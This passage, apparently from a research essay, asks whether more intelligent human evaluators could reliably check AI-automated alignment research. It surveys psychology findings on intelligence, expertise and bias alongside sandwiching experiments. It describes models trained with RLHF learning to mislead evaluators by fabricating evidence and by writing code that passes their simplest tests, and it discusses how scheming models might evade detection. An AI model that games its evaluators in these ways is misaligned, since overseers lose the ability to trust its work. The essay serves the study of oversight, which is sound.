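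The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, then presented negative results as real findings without enough data to support them. A second trial on one of the papers, with a different model, had a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The flaws were also fairly visible, since AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A paper with better-hidden flaws would be a harder test for a reviewer.

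Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as graders because the authors had spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer reviewers have a few hours, and NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line. In the conference's experiments with two committees, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An evaluator at an AI laboratory would probably want something closer to the original authors' knowledge, which is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because the work required experts and days of their time.

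*Into the Unknown* tries to apply expert judgment to more papers than experts read themselves. Scientists help write detailed marking criteria before they see any AI-generated work, and an AI judge applies them. To test whether the marks are reliable, the researchers give each original paper's author three anonymous AI-written follow-ups and ask whether they come close to the original's standard. If the author finds a new kind of weakness, the researchers can add it to the criteria. An expert can therefore improve the marking of many papers by reading a few, but the AI judge will still miss weaknesses that no expert has noticed.

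Errors of interpretation can go unnoticed for months or years, usually until a later experiment gives a conflicting result. Intelligence seems more likely to help find these errors than to help with replication, because the evaluator has to think of other explanations for the data. Knowledge of the field helps the evaluator tell which explanations are plausible. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had plenty of relevant knowledge, so we can't infer from their success how well a very intelligent outsider would have done.

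### Assessing arguments about systems that do not exist yet

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical alignment research from conceptual research on what researchers are aiming for and how they could measure it. Empirical work suits current AI systems better, and conceptual work is harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work, even though the people who run experiments usually do it now and often find it the hardest part of their work.

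By that standard, people did much of the conceptual work in Anthropic's August trial before Claude started. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Before admitting a benchmark, they read roughly 25 of its questions and 25 model responses by hand. They also found that improvements from training against a single benchmark did not generalize. Claude had a clear score to work towards only because people had already made fuzzy judgements about what should go into it. There would be no such benchmark for a failure that nobody has recognised yet.

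The 60-page argument's estimate of remaining risk may be wrong even if no single step contains an error. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. Suppose each paper's method would miss a scheming model half the time. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten methods fail together, the chance that they all miss it rises to about one in ten. An evaluator could check every paper, find no errors, and still underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

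Such an error might show only after the laboratory had deployed the model. Even where experiments can correct a shared mistake, they may take years, and a laboratory with a scheming model might not have that long. Nineteenth-century physicists, though highly intelligent, widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

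Some institutions are trying to improve how research is judged. The Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal for research on understanding and steering AI systems, pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper, so readers can see the reasons for a verdict and dispute them. That should expose careless reviewing, but it may not reveal a mistaken assumption that reviewers and readers share.

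Intelligence would probably help with evaluating conceptual arguments. An evaluator has to keep many claims in mind, notice what they have in common and imagine how they could all be wrong, and no computer program can yet determine whether the arguments are right. But it is hard to confirm that a smarter evaluator's verdicts are better. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests studying hard judgements using research that has since been completed, or questions of the kind used in sandwiching. Researchers could give the same material to evaluators of differing ability and compare how many of the known errors each found.

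## General intelligence and domain expertise as predictors of finding errors

Psychologists have spent most of a century measuring how well intelligence predicts job performance. They know much less about whether it predicts finding errors in someone else's work, which is an evaluator's job. So the assumption that more intelligent people are better at finding errors depends partly on evidence from other tasks. It also has to hold near or beyond the top of the human range, where enhanced evaluators would be, and more intelligence might stop helping before that point.

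### How well intelligence predicts performance at work

Researchers usually express the link between intelligence test scores and job performance as a correlation, where 0 means the scores have no predictive value and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. For decades the standard figure was 0.51, from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998). A reanalysis in 2022 cut it to 0.31. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains the cut and reports a lower figure, 0.23, from 113 studies conducted this century.

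If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, the correlation between them determines how often the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers does the better job. This happens about 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.51, 60% with 0.31 and 57% with 0.23, compared with 50% by chance.

Much of the dispute is about range restriction, which makes a correlation look weaker in a group whose members are similar. Suppose that 15 extra IQ points help an evaluator find ten more of 100 planted errors on average, and that differences in knowledge, care and luck together produce a standard deviation of 17.3 errors. In the general population, where the standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, differences in IQ produce a standard deviation of ten errors. The squares of the two standard deviations add, so the total standard deviation is 20 errors, and the correlation between IQ and errors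 found is 10/20, or 0.5.

Now suppose a laboratory hires only people with high IQs, and the standard deviation among its staff is 5 points. IQ then adds a spread of only 3.3 errors while everything else still adds 17.3, and the correlation drops to 0.19. An extra 15 points would still help an evaluator find ten more errors, but someone who studied only the laboratory's staff might conclude that intelligence hardly matters. Enhancement is meant to produce people well outside the range that laboratories hire from now, so the gain from extra IQ points matters more to the proposal than the correlation does.

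Statisticians can correct for range restriction if they know how much narrower the group's range of scores is than that of the pool it came from. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers corrected too much. Those researchers took the size of the correction from studies that tested applicants and followed up the ones who got the job, then applied it to studies of existing staff, which made up about 80% of the total. Employers had mostly chosen existing staff in other ways, so their scores were less restricted.

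Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend something close to the old figure. They object that the lower estimates use supervisors' ratings, which depend on office politics and on how much of the work a supervisor sees. Some older studies instead used hands-on tests, which score workers as they do parts of their job. They calculate a correlation of 0.49 between intelligence and hands-on performance from those studies, compared with 0.27 for supervisors' ratings.

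Sackett and colleagues had already argued that hands-on tests measure what people can do at full effort, while ratings measure what they usually do, and that intelligence matters more for the former. Cucina and Hayes doubt that people always try their hardest on such tests. An evaluator deciding whether to rely on the 60-page argument would presumably be trying hard, so the higher figure may be the better guide. The lower figure may be a better guide for tracing hundreds of numbers from a paper back to its code, where effort and patience matter more.

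Even the higher figure leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained. The correlations also come from comparing people who differ in many ways, including schooling, so raising someone's intelligence might improve their work less than the correlations suggest.

### Whether more intelligence still helps at the top

Lubinski and Benbow (2021) say in *Intellectual Precocity* that the popular idea that intelligence stops mattering above some threshold is a myth that comes from badly designed studies. The top 1% spans more than a third of the whole range of ability, but if a test is too easy, for example, everyone in that group gets nearly full marks and researchers cannot see how they differ.

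The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Lubinski and Benbow run, avoids the problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college admissions test for students several years older. One analysis divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% for their age, into quarters by score. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research, received a patent or reached a high income.

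Better universities do not seem to explain this, since Lubinski and Benbow report similar findings after controlling for people's education and the calibre of their university. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* compares 1,586 participants with others who had the same level of degree. People with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication, whether their degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate.

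The study also followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. By mid-career, 44% had a doctorate, compared with under 2% of the general population, and 15% had a patent, compared with 1%. Nearly all had estimated IQs of 160 or more, at least 4 SD above average. This is good evidence against a threshold below that level, but little evidence about the 7 SD that Benson-Tilsen hopes for, because nobody has tested people that far above average.

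People earn patents and publications for having ideas, though, and a person can have many good ideas but judge other people's carelessly. These outcomes also depend on interests and ambition. More than half of the 320 never earned a doctorate, and only 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. A laboratory could not count on a very intelligent person wanting to spend a career checking alignment research, or being good at it.

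People with the same overall score can also have very different strengths. In a study of 563 people, spatial ability scores helped predict whether their later creative work would be in fields such as the humanities or engineering, even after accounting for mathematical and verbal scores. Checking a proof and judging a conceptual argument may likewise suit different people. Raising *g* would not guarantee a gain in the particular ability an evaluator needs.

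### How far knowledge can replace intelligence

Most jobs require knowledge as well as intelligence, and a few experiments have tried to separate the two. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) chose 64 American pupils aged about 12 to 14 and divided them into four equal groups by whether they were good or poor readers and whether they knew a lot about baseball. All the pupils read an account of half an inning, then re-enacted it with wooden figures on a model field.

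Schneider, Körkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, ran a similar experiment with 576 German schoolchildren and a story about a soccer match. They divided the children by soccer knowledge and by score on a verbal ability test. The story contained planted contradictions, such as describing the hero as a fast player and later as slow and sluggish. The table gives the average results, which for the soccer story cover only the seventh graders, the oldest children.

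| Group | Recht and Leslie: correct moves, out of 40 | Schneider and colleagues: contradictions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| High ability, high knowledge | 31.4 | 1.50 |
| Low ability, high knowledge | 27.5 | 1.11 |
| High ability, low knowledge | 18.8 | 0.88 |
| Low ability, low knowledge | 13.9 | 0.77 |

Knowledge mattered more than ability in both experiments. Poor readers who knew baseball did far better than good readers who did not. Recht and Leslie found no statistically significant effect of reading ability and concluded that knowledge can compensate for low ability.

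Reading ability may still have made a difference in their experiment. Good readers made four or five more correct moves than poor readers with similar knowledge, and the overall effect of ability fell just short of statistical significance. With 16 pupils in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

In the soccer experiment, ability also mattered most for finding contradictions, the task closest to an evaluator's. Among seventh graders, the more able children found significantly more of them. Ability had no significant effect on how many details children remembered or how well they filled in missing information. Schneider and colleagues note that a reader did not always need to know about soccer to spot a contradiction. Even the best group found only half of the contradictions. The evidence is weak, since there were only three to find and ability made no significant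 difference among younger children.

In a later soccer study, *Expertise, aptitude, and strategic remembering*, Schneider and Bjorklund asked children to sort and then recall items. Children with high IQs recalled more than children with low IQs, even when both groups were soccer experts. Experts with low IQs did about as well as novices with high IQs.

An enhanced evaluator would have years to learn the field, so the relevant comparison is between two specialists, one more intelligent than the other. The more able experts did better in the baseball experiment, in Schneider and Bjorklund's recall task, and, among older children, at finding contradictions. Ability helped much less than knowledge of the game in the baseball experiment, but the two benefits were closer in size in the other tasks. Writers often use studies like these to argue that knowledge matters more than intelligence. That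 would be a good reason for a laboratory to hire an ordinary machine learning specialist over a brilliant outsider, but not over an equally knowledgeable and more intelligent specialist.

For adults, GPQA gives some idea of how much knowledge can matter. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over half an hour per question. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a simple correction suggests that the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

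GPQA's question writers wanted outsiders to get the answers wrong, so the gap between experts and outsiders is probably larger than it would be for typical questions in these fields. The gap would also shrink if outsiders had two years to study instead of half an hour. Still, an evaluator with a high IQ and a search engine might do little better than guess when judging a specialist's claim, and might not realise it.

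Intelligence helps people acquire domain knowledge. Cucina and Hayes cite a study of 26,097 trainees at ten US Navy schools in which intelligence correlated at 0.55 with training performance. They also calculate a correlation of 0.50 between intelligence and scores on job knowledge tests. An employer who hires the most knowledgeable applicants therefore tends to hire intelligent ones too. Faster learning might benefit an enhanced evaluator more than sharper reading of any one paper.

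### What happens as people become experts

Perhaps intelligence helps people learn a skill but matters less once they have it. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that experts develop mental methods that bypass their general abilities. Chess is a good place to test this because ratings based on tournament results measure skill objectively.

*The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between cognitive ability and chess skill. For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. It was also higher among young players than among adults.

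That pattern is consistent with Ericsson's view, but range restriction could also produce it. The researchers suggested, in remarks quoted in American Council on Science and Health's *Chess Success*, that upper-level players may be "a winnowed distribution of cognitive ability". Players also earn a ranking through skill, so a ranked player of average intelligence probably has some other strength, such as long practice. Among ranked players, differences in practice then partly offset differences in intelligence, which lowers the correlation further even if intelligence helps everyone equally.

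The evidence from ordinary jobs supports Ericsson less. Burgoyne and colleagues cite several studies in which intelligence predicted performance as well for experienced workers as for new ones. Intelligence seems to keep helping experts, though the evidence from chess makes it uncertain how much.

### How many errors experts find

Peer review offers the most direct evidence on how good trained people are at finding errors in research. Schroter and colleagues (2008) took three already accepted papers, inserted nine major errors and five minor ones, and sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and that on average they found about three or fewer of the nine major errors.

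A leading journal relied on these reviewers, yet they missed about two-thirds of the serious mistakes. Their ordinary reviewing habits may be part of the reason, because a reviewer who finds two fatal flaws has little reason to look for seven more. An evaluator at a laboratory might find more if they had more time and knew that the decision to train a new model depended on the result. Even so, intelligence and expertise don't guarantee that a reader will notice what is wrong with a paper.

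Training, the usual remedy, has a poor record. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and finds no effect of training on review quality, though the trials varied and the estimate is imprecise. The training was mostly light, such as workshops, self-study packages and feedback from editors. Years of specialised practice might do more.

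Journals also have trouble predicting who will review well. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) examined editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers. Most of the qualifications it considered, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict better reviews. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites contrary evidence that reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology get higher ratings. Editors' ratings are an uncertain guide to whether a reviewer finds errors, since a thoughtful and courteous review may still miss a fatal flaw.

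None of these results shows how much the reviewers' intelligence mattered, but the BMJ experiment allows a rough estimate of how much it could matter. For one of the papers, reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, with an SD of 1.9. If the reviewers' IQs had an SD of 10 points and a correlation of 0.3 with the number of errors found, a reviewer whose IQ was 30 points above the group's average would find about 1.7 more errors than average, or 4.3 in total.

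The reviewer would find about 65% more errors than a colleague of average IQ for the group, which is a large improvement, but would still miss more than half of the errors in the paper. With a correlation of 0.1, the reviewer would find only about 3.2 errors. Both the correlation and the assumption that each extra IQ point keeps helping by the same amount are guesses. Code review would be a good way to measure the correlation, because experimenters can plant bugs, count how many each programmer finds, and test the programmers' reasoning ability and knowledge separately.

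### When experts disagree about what counts as an error

Counting planted errors works because somebody knows where the errors are, but in some cases even experts cannot agree whether there is an error. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident in their verdicts than those who accepted it.

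All of these people knew far more mathematics than the argument required, and presumably most were highly intelligent. The difference between pure and applied mathematicians suggests that the two groups had different ideas of what a proof must spell out. Making all of them more intelligent might help each apply their own standard more accurately, but it would not necessarily give them the same standard.

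Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the proofs using standard methods were valid. They disagreed about two others, one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, and realised that colleagues might judge those two differently. Mathematicians have had a very long time to develop standard methods and still disagree about arguments that depart from them, and much of the work in conceptual alignment research falls outside standard methods.

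### What this means for a young field

Alignment researchers have much less settled knowledge than chess players or mathematicians, which arguably makes intelligence more important. In the baseball experiment, good readers did worse than poor readers who knew the game. But no group of evaluators has comparable knowledge of how a much more capable AI system will behave, so the best reasoners may have the advantage. The chess results weakly support this, because intelligence was most strongly linked to skill among less skilled players.

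Chess beginners, however, find out when they have made bad moves, because they lose games. Navy trainees have instructors who know the right answers. Intelligence predicts how quickly people learn in such settings, but an evaluator who approves a bad argument about future AI systems might not find out for years. If nobody corrects these mistakes, a very intelligent evaluator could become more experienced and confident over a decade without becoming more accurate. Intelligence also does not reliably protect people from bias in their reasoning.

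Both arguments seem right to me, and they are compatible. Intelligence may matter more relative to expertise in alignment than it does in medicine, because there is less expertise to have. But people should trust even the best evaluator's verdict less than a good doctor's diagnosis, because the evaluator has had fewer chances to learn from mistakes. So enhanced evaluators might be clearly better than laboratories' current evaluators and still not be good enough.

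How much better they would be probably depends on the kind of error. Suppose the second part of the 60-page argument assumes that the larger model cannot tell when people are testing it, while the third part relies on evidence that it can. A careful reader could notice the contradiction without knowing how such models behave, just as a child could notice that the fast soccer player had become slow. The soccer experiment gives some reason to expect more intelligent readers to find more errors of this sort.

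A false assumption that fits everything else in the argument is harder to catch. An intelligent evaluator may be better at thinking of alternatives to it, but needs evidence to tell which is true. Specialists in machine learning can often supply that evidence for experiments on existing models, but they may have little more evidence than a newcomer about how a future system will behave. Yudkowsky's doubts about bringing in geniuses from other fields are most persuasive here.

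Laboratories could create some of the missing feedback by planting flaws in alignment papers and revealing them after evaluators have reviewed the papers. They could also estimate how much reasoning ability and knowledge of machine learning each contribute to finding flaws by recruiting evaluators who differ in both, as Recht and Leslie did with reading ability and knowledge of baseball. This would not require enhanced humans. But laboratories could plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about, so evaluators who became very good at finding those might still miss a mistake that the whole field is making.

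## Why intelligent evaluators can still be misled

An evaluator who is able to find an error may still miss it and approve the work. People check a conclusion less carefully when they want it to be true, and they tend to trust a system that has usually been right. An AI system trained on evaluators' approval may also learn to make the errors they overlook. If greater intelligence does not help with these problems, tests that use planted errors may overstate how much smarter evaluators would improve verification.

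### Biases that shrink with ability, and some that do not

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's own opinions or side. To test for it, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash, and 78% of them thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students of above-median intelligence showed as much bias as the rest.

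Stanovich and West also found myside bias on 15 other issues. Smokers, for example, were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was no smaller among the more able students on any of the 15. In *What intelligence tests miss*, published by the British Psychological Society, their research group describes myside bias as virtually independent of intelligence. Because the participants were university students, their narrow range of ability could hide a modest effect, but several of the correlations were zero.

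Many other biases do shrink with ability. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) cites several studies in which people who were better at solving unfamiliar problems also did better on tests of rationality. One common task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, if everything that people smoke is healthy, and people smoke cigarettes, it follows that cigarettes are healthy, even though that conclusion is false. The instructions tell people to set aside what they know about cigarettes, and more able people are better at doing so.

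The students in the car experiment each saw only one version of the question, and nobody told them to set aside their loyalties. Under those conditions, intelligence also gives little protection against several other errors, such as anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number. Intelligence seems to help people correct a bias once something alerts them to it, but helps them much less to notice it unprompted. An evaluator reading the 60-page argument is in much the same position as the students, because nobody shows the evaluator how they would have judged the same evidence for the opposite conclusion.

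Intelligent people may also be overconfident about their own objectivity. In a 2012 study, West, Stanovich and a colleague found that the bias blind spot, the tendency to think that one is less biased than other people, was if anything slightly larger among people who scored higher on tests of ability. The same people were less prone to most biases, according to a LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, which disputes the magazine's claim that the study showed smart people to be more biased in general. Able people might therefore be right to think themselves less biased than average. But the size of a person's blind spot in the study had little to do with how well they did on actual tests of bias, so a laboratory should not take an enhanced evaluator's word that they have considered an argument impartially.

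### Whether ability makes bias worse

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues made the more worrying claim that able people use their ability to defend what they already believe. For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then a table of results from a made-up experiment. The table was about a skin cream for some participants and a ban on carrying concealed handguns for others.

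The tables were easy to misread. Suppose 200 patients who used a cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 patients who did not use it got better and 20 got worse. The cream looks effective because 200 is the largest number. But 71% of the patients who used it improved, compared with 83% of those who did not use it, so the cream probably does harm. In the real experiment, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer.

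About 75% of the most numerate tenth read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% did when the table was about guns. Liberal Democrats did better when the data showed that the gun ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the data showed the opposite. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people did the harder calculation only when the easy answer was unwelcome.

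The result became famous but has not held up well. The original estimate was imprecise, with a margin of error of 16 points on the 20-point difference between the two gaps. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. One of the mixed results comes from *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), where more numerate Swedes were less biased about refugees and crime but more biased about gender quotas.

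Kahan had argued that the failed replications used small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested five political topics on a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, recruited from a panel that one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. People were 9 points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, and numeracy helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, the more numerate half showed less bias than the less numerate half, but the difference was not statistically significant.

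*Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) offers an explanation for the lack of a link between skill at calculation and bias. In three studies with 2,799 participants, people found the correct answer more often when they liked it, but not because they had found valid statistical reasons for it. They often had bad reasons for a correct answer. If people reach a welcome conclusion without doing the calculation, being good at calculation makes little difference to the bias.

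This evidence is fairly encouraging for enhancement, because smarter evaluators would probably be more accurate without being more biased. Suppose an enhanced evaluator is 20 points more accurate than a colleague on every argument, and both are 9 points more accurate when they like the conclusion. The enhanced evaluator would then judge unwelcome arguments better than the colleague judges welcome ones. But if all of a laboratory's evaluators hoped that its next model was safe, their remaining bias would push every verdict in the same direction, and adding more evaluators with the same hope would not cancel it out.

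Ability may even reduce bias in some settings. Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacious arguments about issues such as nuclear power and euthanasia. People who scored higher on a combined measure of scientific reasoning and thinking style were less likely to accept fallacies. The correlation between score and acceptance was −0.39 for fallacies that supported their own views and −0.11 for fallacies that opposed them, which nearly everyone found easy to reject. Marin and colleagues had told participants to be objective, which may have given the better reasoners the prompt that was missing from the car experiment. Even so, attitudes explained about 21% of the variation in ratings, and the combined measure only about 7%.

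Knowledge may not remove the bias either. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked Germans to judge whether factual claims about climate and migration were true. They found that ideological bias was distinct from both formal education and political knowledge.

Kahan and colleagues note that an ordinary citizen loses nothing by being wrong about gun control but may lose friends by disagreeing with them about it. An evaluator has more reason to get the answer right, but may also have built a career on one theory of how models behave, or work for an employer who is eager to start training. So the size of the bias in political experiments is a poor guide to its size in a laboratory.

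### Trusting a system that is usually right

People also tend to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency in people overseeing AI. They recruited 192 people online and gave them questions that were hard to answer without specialist knowledge, along with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They would score 75% by copying its answers, and could do better only by working out when not to trust it.

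Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. A laboratory might still want to use the method if it would tolerate more unnecessary rejections to get fewer false acceptances.

In a second study, participants read the model's long answers and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, so giving evaluators more time and a search engine can strengthen their belief in a wrong answer. Guidance from the model on how to check its claims gave no overall advantage.

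Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outscored both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because they talked longer about harder questions, not because the conversation misled them. People working with the model could have outscored it by answering the questions they knew and copying its answers to the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know. Recchia and colleagues did not test whether more intelligent people were better at knowing when to distrust the model.

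### Training a system against its evaluator

When developers train a model on people's verdicts, the errors start to depend on who is checking, unlike those discussed so far. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. Human ratings are expensive, so developers usually reward the model based on automatically predicted ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects the people who check a model's answers. Their models had about 7 billion parameters and were very weak by 2026 standards. One answered questions about long passages, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Another wrote short programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one.

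| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers people approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, a stand-in for evaluators' tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training the models raised the share of all answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when checking the trained model's work, so they had not become lazy. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first.

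The programming result shows how a system can learn an evaluator's habits. Because the students usually ran only two or three simple tests, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Its wrong programs could then pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem was the gap between what people approved and what was true, which a smarter evaluator could narrow.

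A simple model shows how much this might help. Suppose 20% of an AI system's papers are sound, 70% have flaws the evaluator always sees, and 10% have flaws the evaluator never sees. The evaluator approves 90% of the sound papers and rejects the rest because they are hard to follow. The evaluator approves all the papers with hidden flaws because they are easy to follow. Each round of training makes each kind of paper more common in proportion to how often the evaluator approves it.

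The first round of training eliminates the papers with visible flaws, which raises the share of sound papers from 20% to 64%. After that, the evaluator approves papers with hidden flaws slightly more often than sound ones, so the flawed papers become more common with each round. After 20 rounds, the share of sound papers is back to 20%, but the evaluator approves 98% of papers, up from 28% at the start. Someone who saw only the approval rate would wrongly conclude that the training had gone very well.

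| Evaluator | Sound papers at the start | After 1 round | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses flaws in 10% of papers, approves 90% of sound ones | 20% | 64% | 20% |
| Misses flaws in 2% of papers, approves 90% of sound ones | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Misses flaws in 2% of papers, approves 98% of sound ones | 20% | 91% | 87% |

An enhanced evaluator who misses far fewer flaws does much better, but the share of research that is sound still falls as training continues. It falls much more slowly if the evaluator also recognises nearly all the sound work, including work that is hard to follow. This ability may be as good a reason to want intelligent evaluators as their ability to catch errors. Real training is more complicated because a system may learn to do better research or find new kinds of hidden flaw, and developers can stop early.

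By the end of training, each of these evaluators approves every flawed paper that the system still writes. The enhanced evaluators see fewer flawed papers, but even they cannot detect the remaining flaws, and a colleague of ordinary ability probably could not point them out. A laboratory could keep some evaluators' verdicts out of training and use those people to audit the result. But Wen and colleagues' programs passed tests that the model had never seen, so the auditors would need different blind spots from the evaluators used in training. Enhanced evaluators might therefore be more useful as auditors than as a source of training feedback.

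### Combining intelligence with other safeguards

Supporters of enhancement can reply that nobody proposes to rely on intelligence alone. A laboratory could also train its evaluators in calibration, or matching their confidence to how often they are right, and have someone argue against every paper. These methods might give intelligent people the prompt they need to correct for their biases. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers more often said they were completely confident in a wrong answer after the model had been trained with RLHF, a mistake that calibration training targets.

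Existing evidence supports parts of this reply. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants caught more of the model's mistakes after reading arguments for both answers. In Marin and colleagues' study, better reasoners rejected more fallacious arguments for their own side when told to be objective. But McKenna and Dunning found that statistical training did not reduce people's bias towards conclusions they liked. Unlike statistical training, calibration training shows people their own mistakes, but it needs questions with known answers.

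None of these experiments tested intelligence, calibration training and adversarial review together. Wen and colleagues say they did not study evaluators of differing ability, and suggest that someone should. A code review experiment could test all three factors by recruiting programmers of differing ability, giving some of them calibration training, and including an opponent in some of the reviews. Researchers would also need to train a separate model on the verdicts of each ability group. Otherwise, the more able programmers might look better only because no model had learned what they miss.

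## Human judges in sandwiching and debate experiments

Several research teams have studied how people judge answers that AI systems or human experts argued for. Most were comparing oversight methods, so they treated differences between judges as a nuisance. Their results still give some idea of how much the choice of judge matters.

### The participants who were too good

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to practise supervising very capable systems before they exist. If an oversight method worked on the first attempt at each of many tasks, that would be some reason to trust it on tasks that no expert can check.

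Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of the idea in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They hired ten people through a data-labelling company. Five answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exams that often require specialist knowledge. The other five answered questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on stories of about 5,000 words, and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Both groups could question an AI assistant that was often wrong and very weak by 2026 standards.

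| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| The person left out of each group, alone | 84% | 89% |
| Experts, estimated | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model did alone, which Bowman and colleagues found encouraging. Recchia and colleagues later suggested that people may have done this by answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group for scoring far above the others without help. Sandwiching requires people who lack something the model has, and these two didn't seem to lack it. Bowman and colleagues could not rule out cheating, but thought one was unusually good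 at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

In both groups, the best person working alone beat four others who had the model's help and pooled their answers. Two people are a tiny sample, and evaluating the 60-page argument takes more than knowing trivia or reading fast. Even so, choosing the right judge may matter as much as choosing the right method, and a sandwiching experiment can easily miss this by excluding anyone who doesn't need help.

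The participants earned at least $20 an hour whatever they scored. They saw the correct answer after every question, but this hardly improved their later answers. They were also too confident. On the 84 exam questions where the group's vote had the highest confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

### Debates about a hidden story

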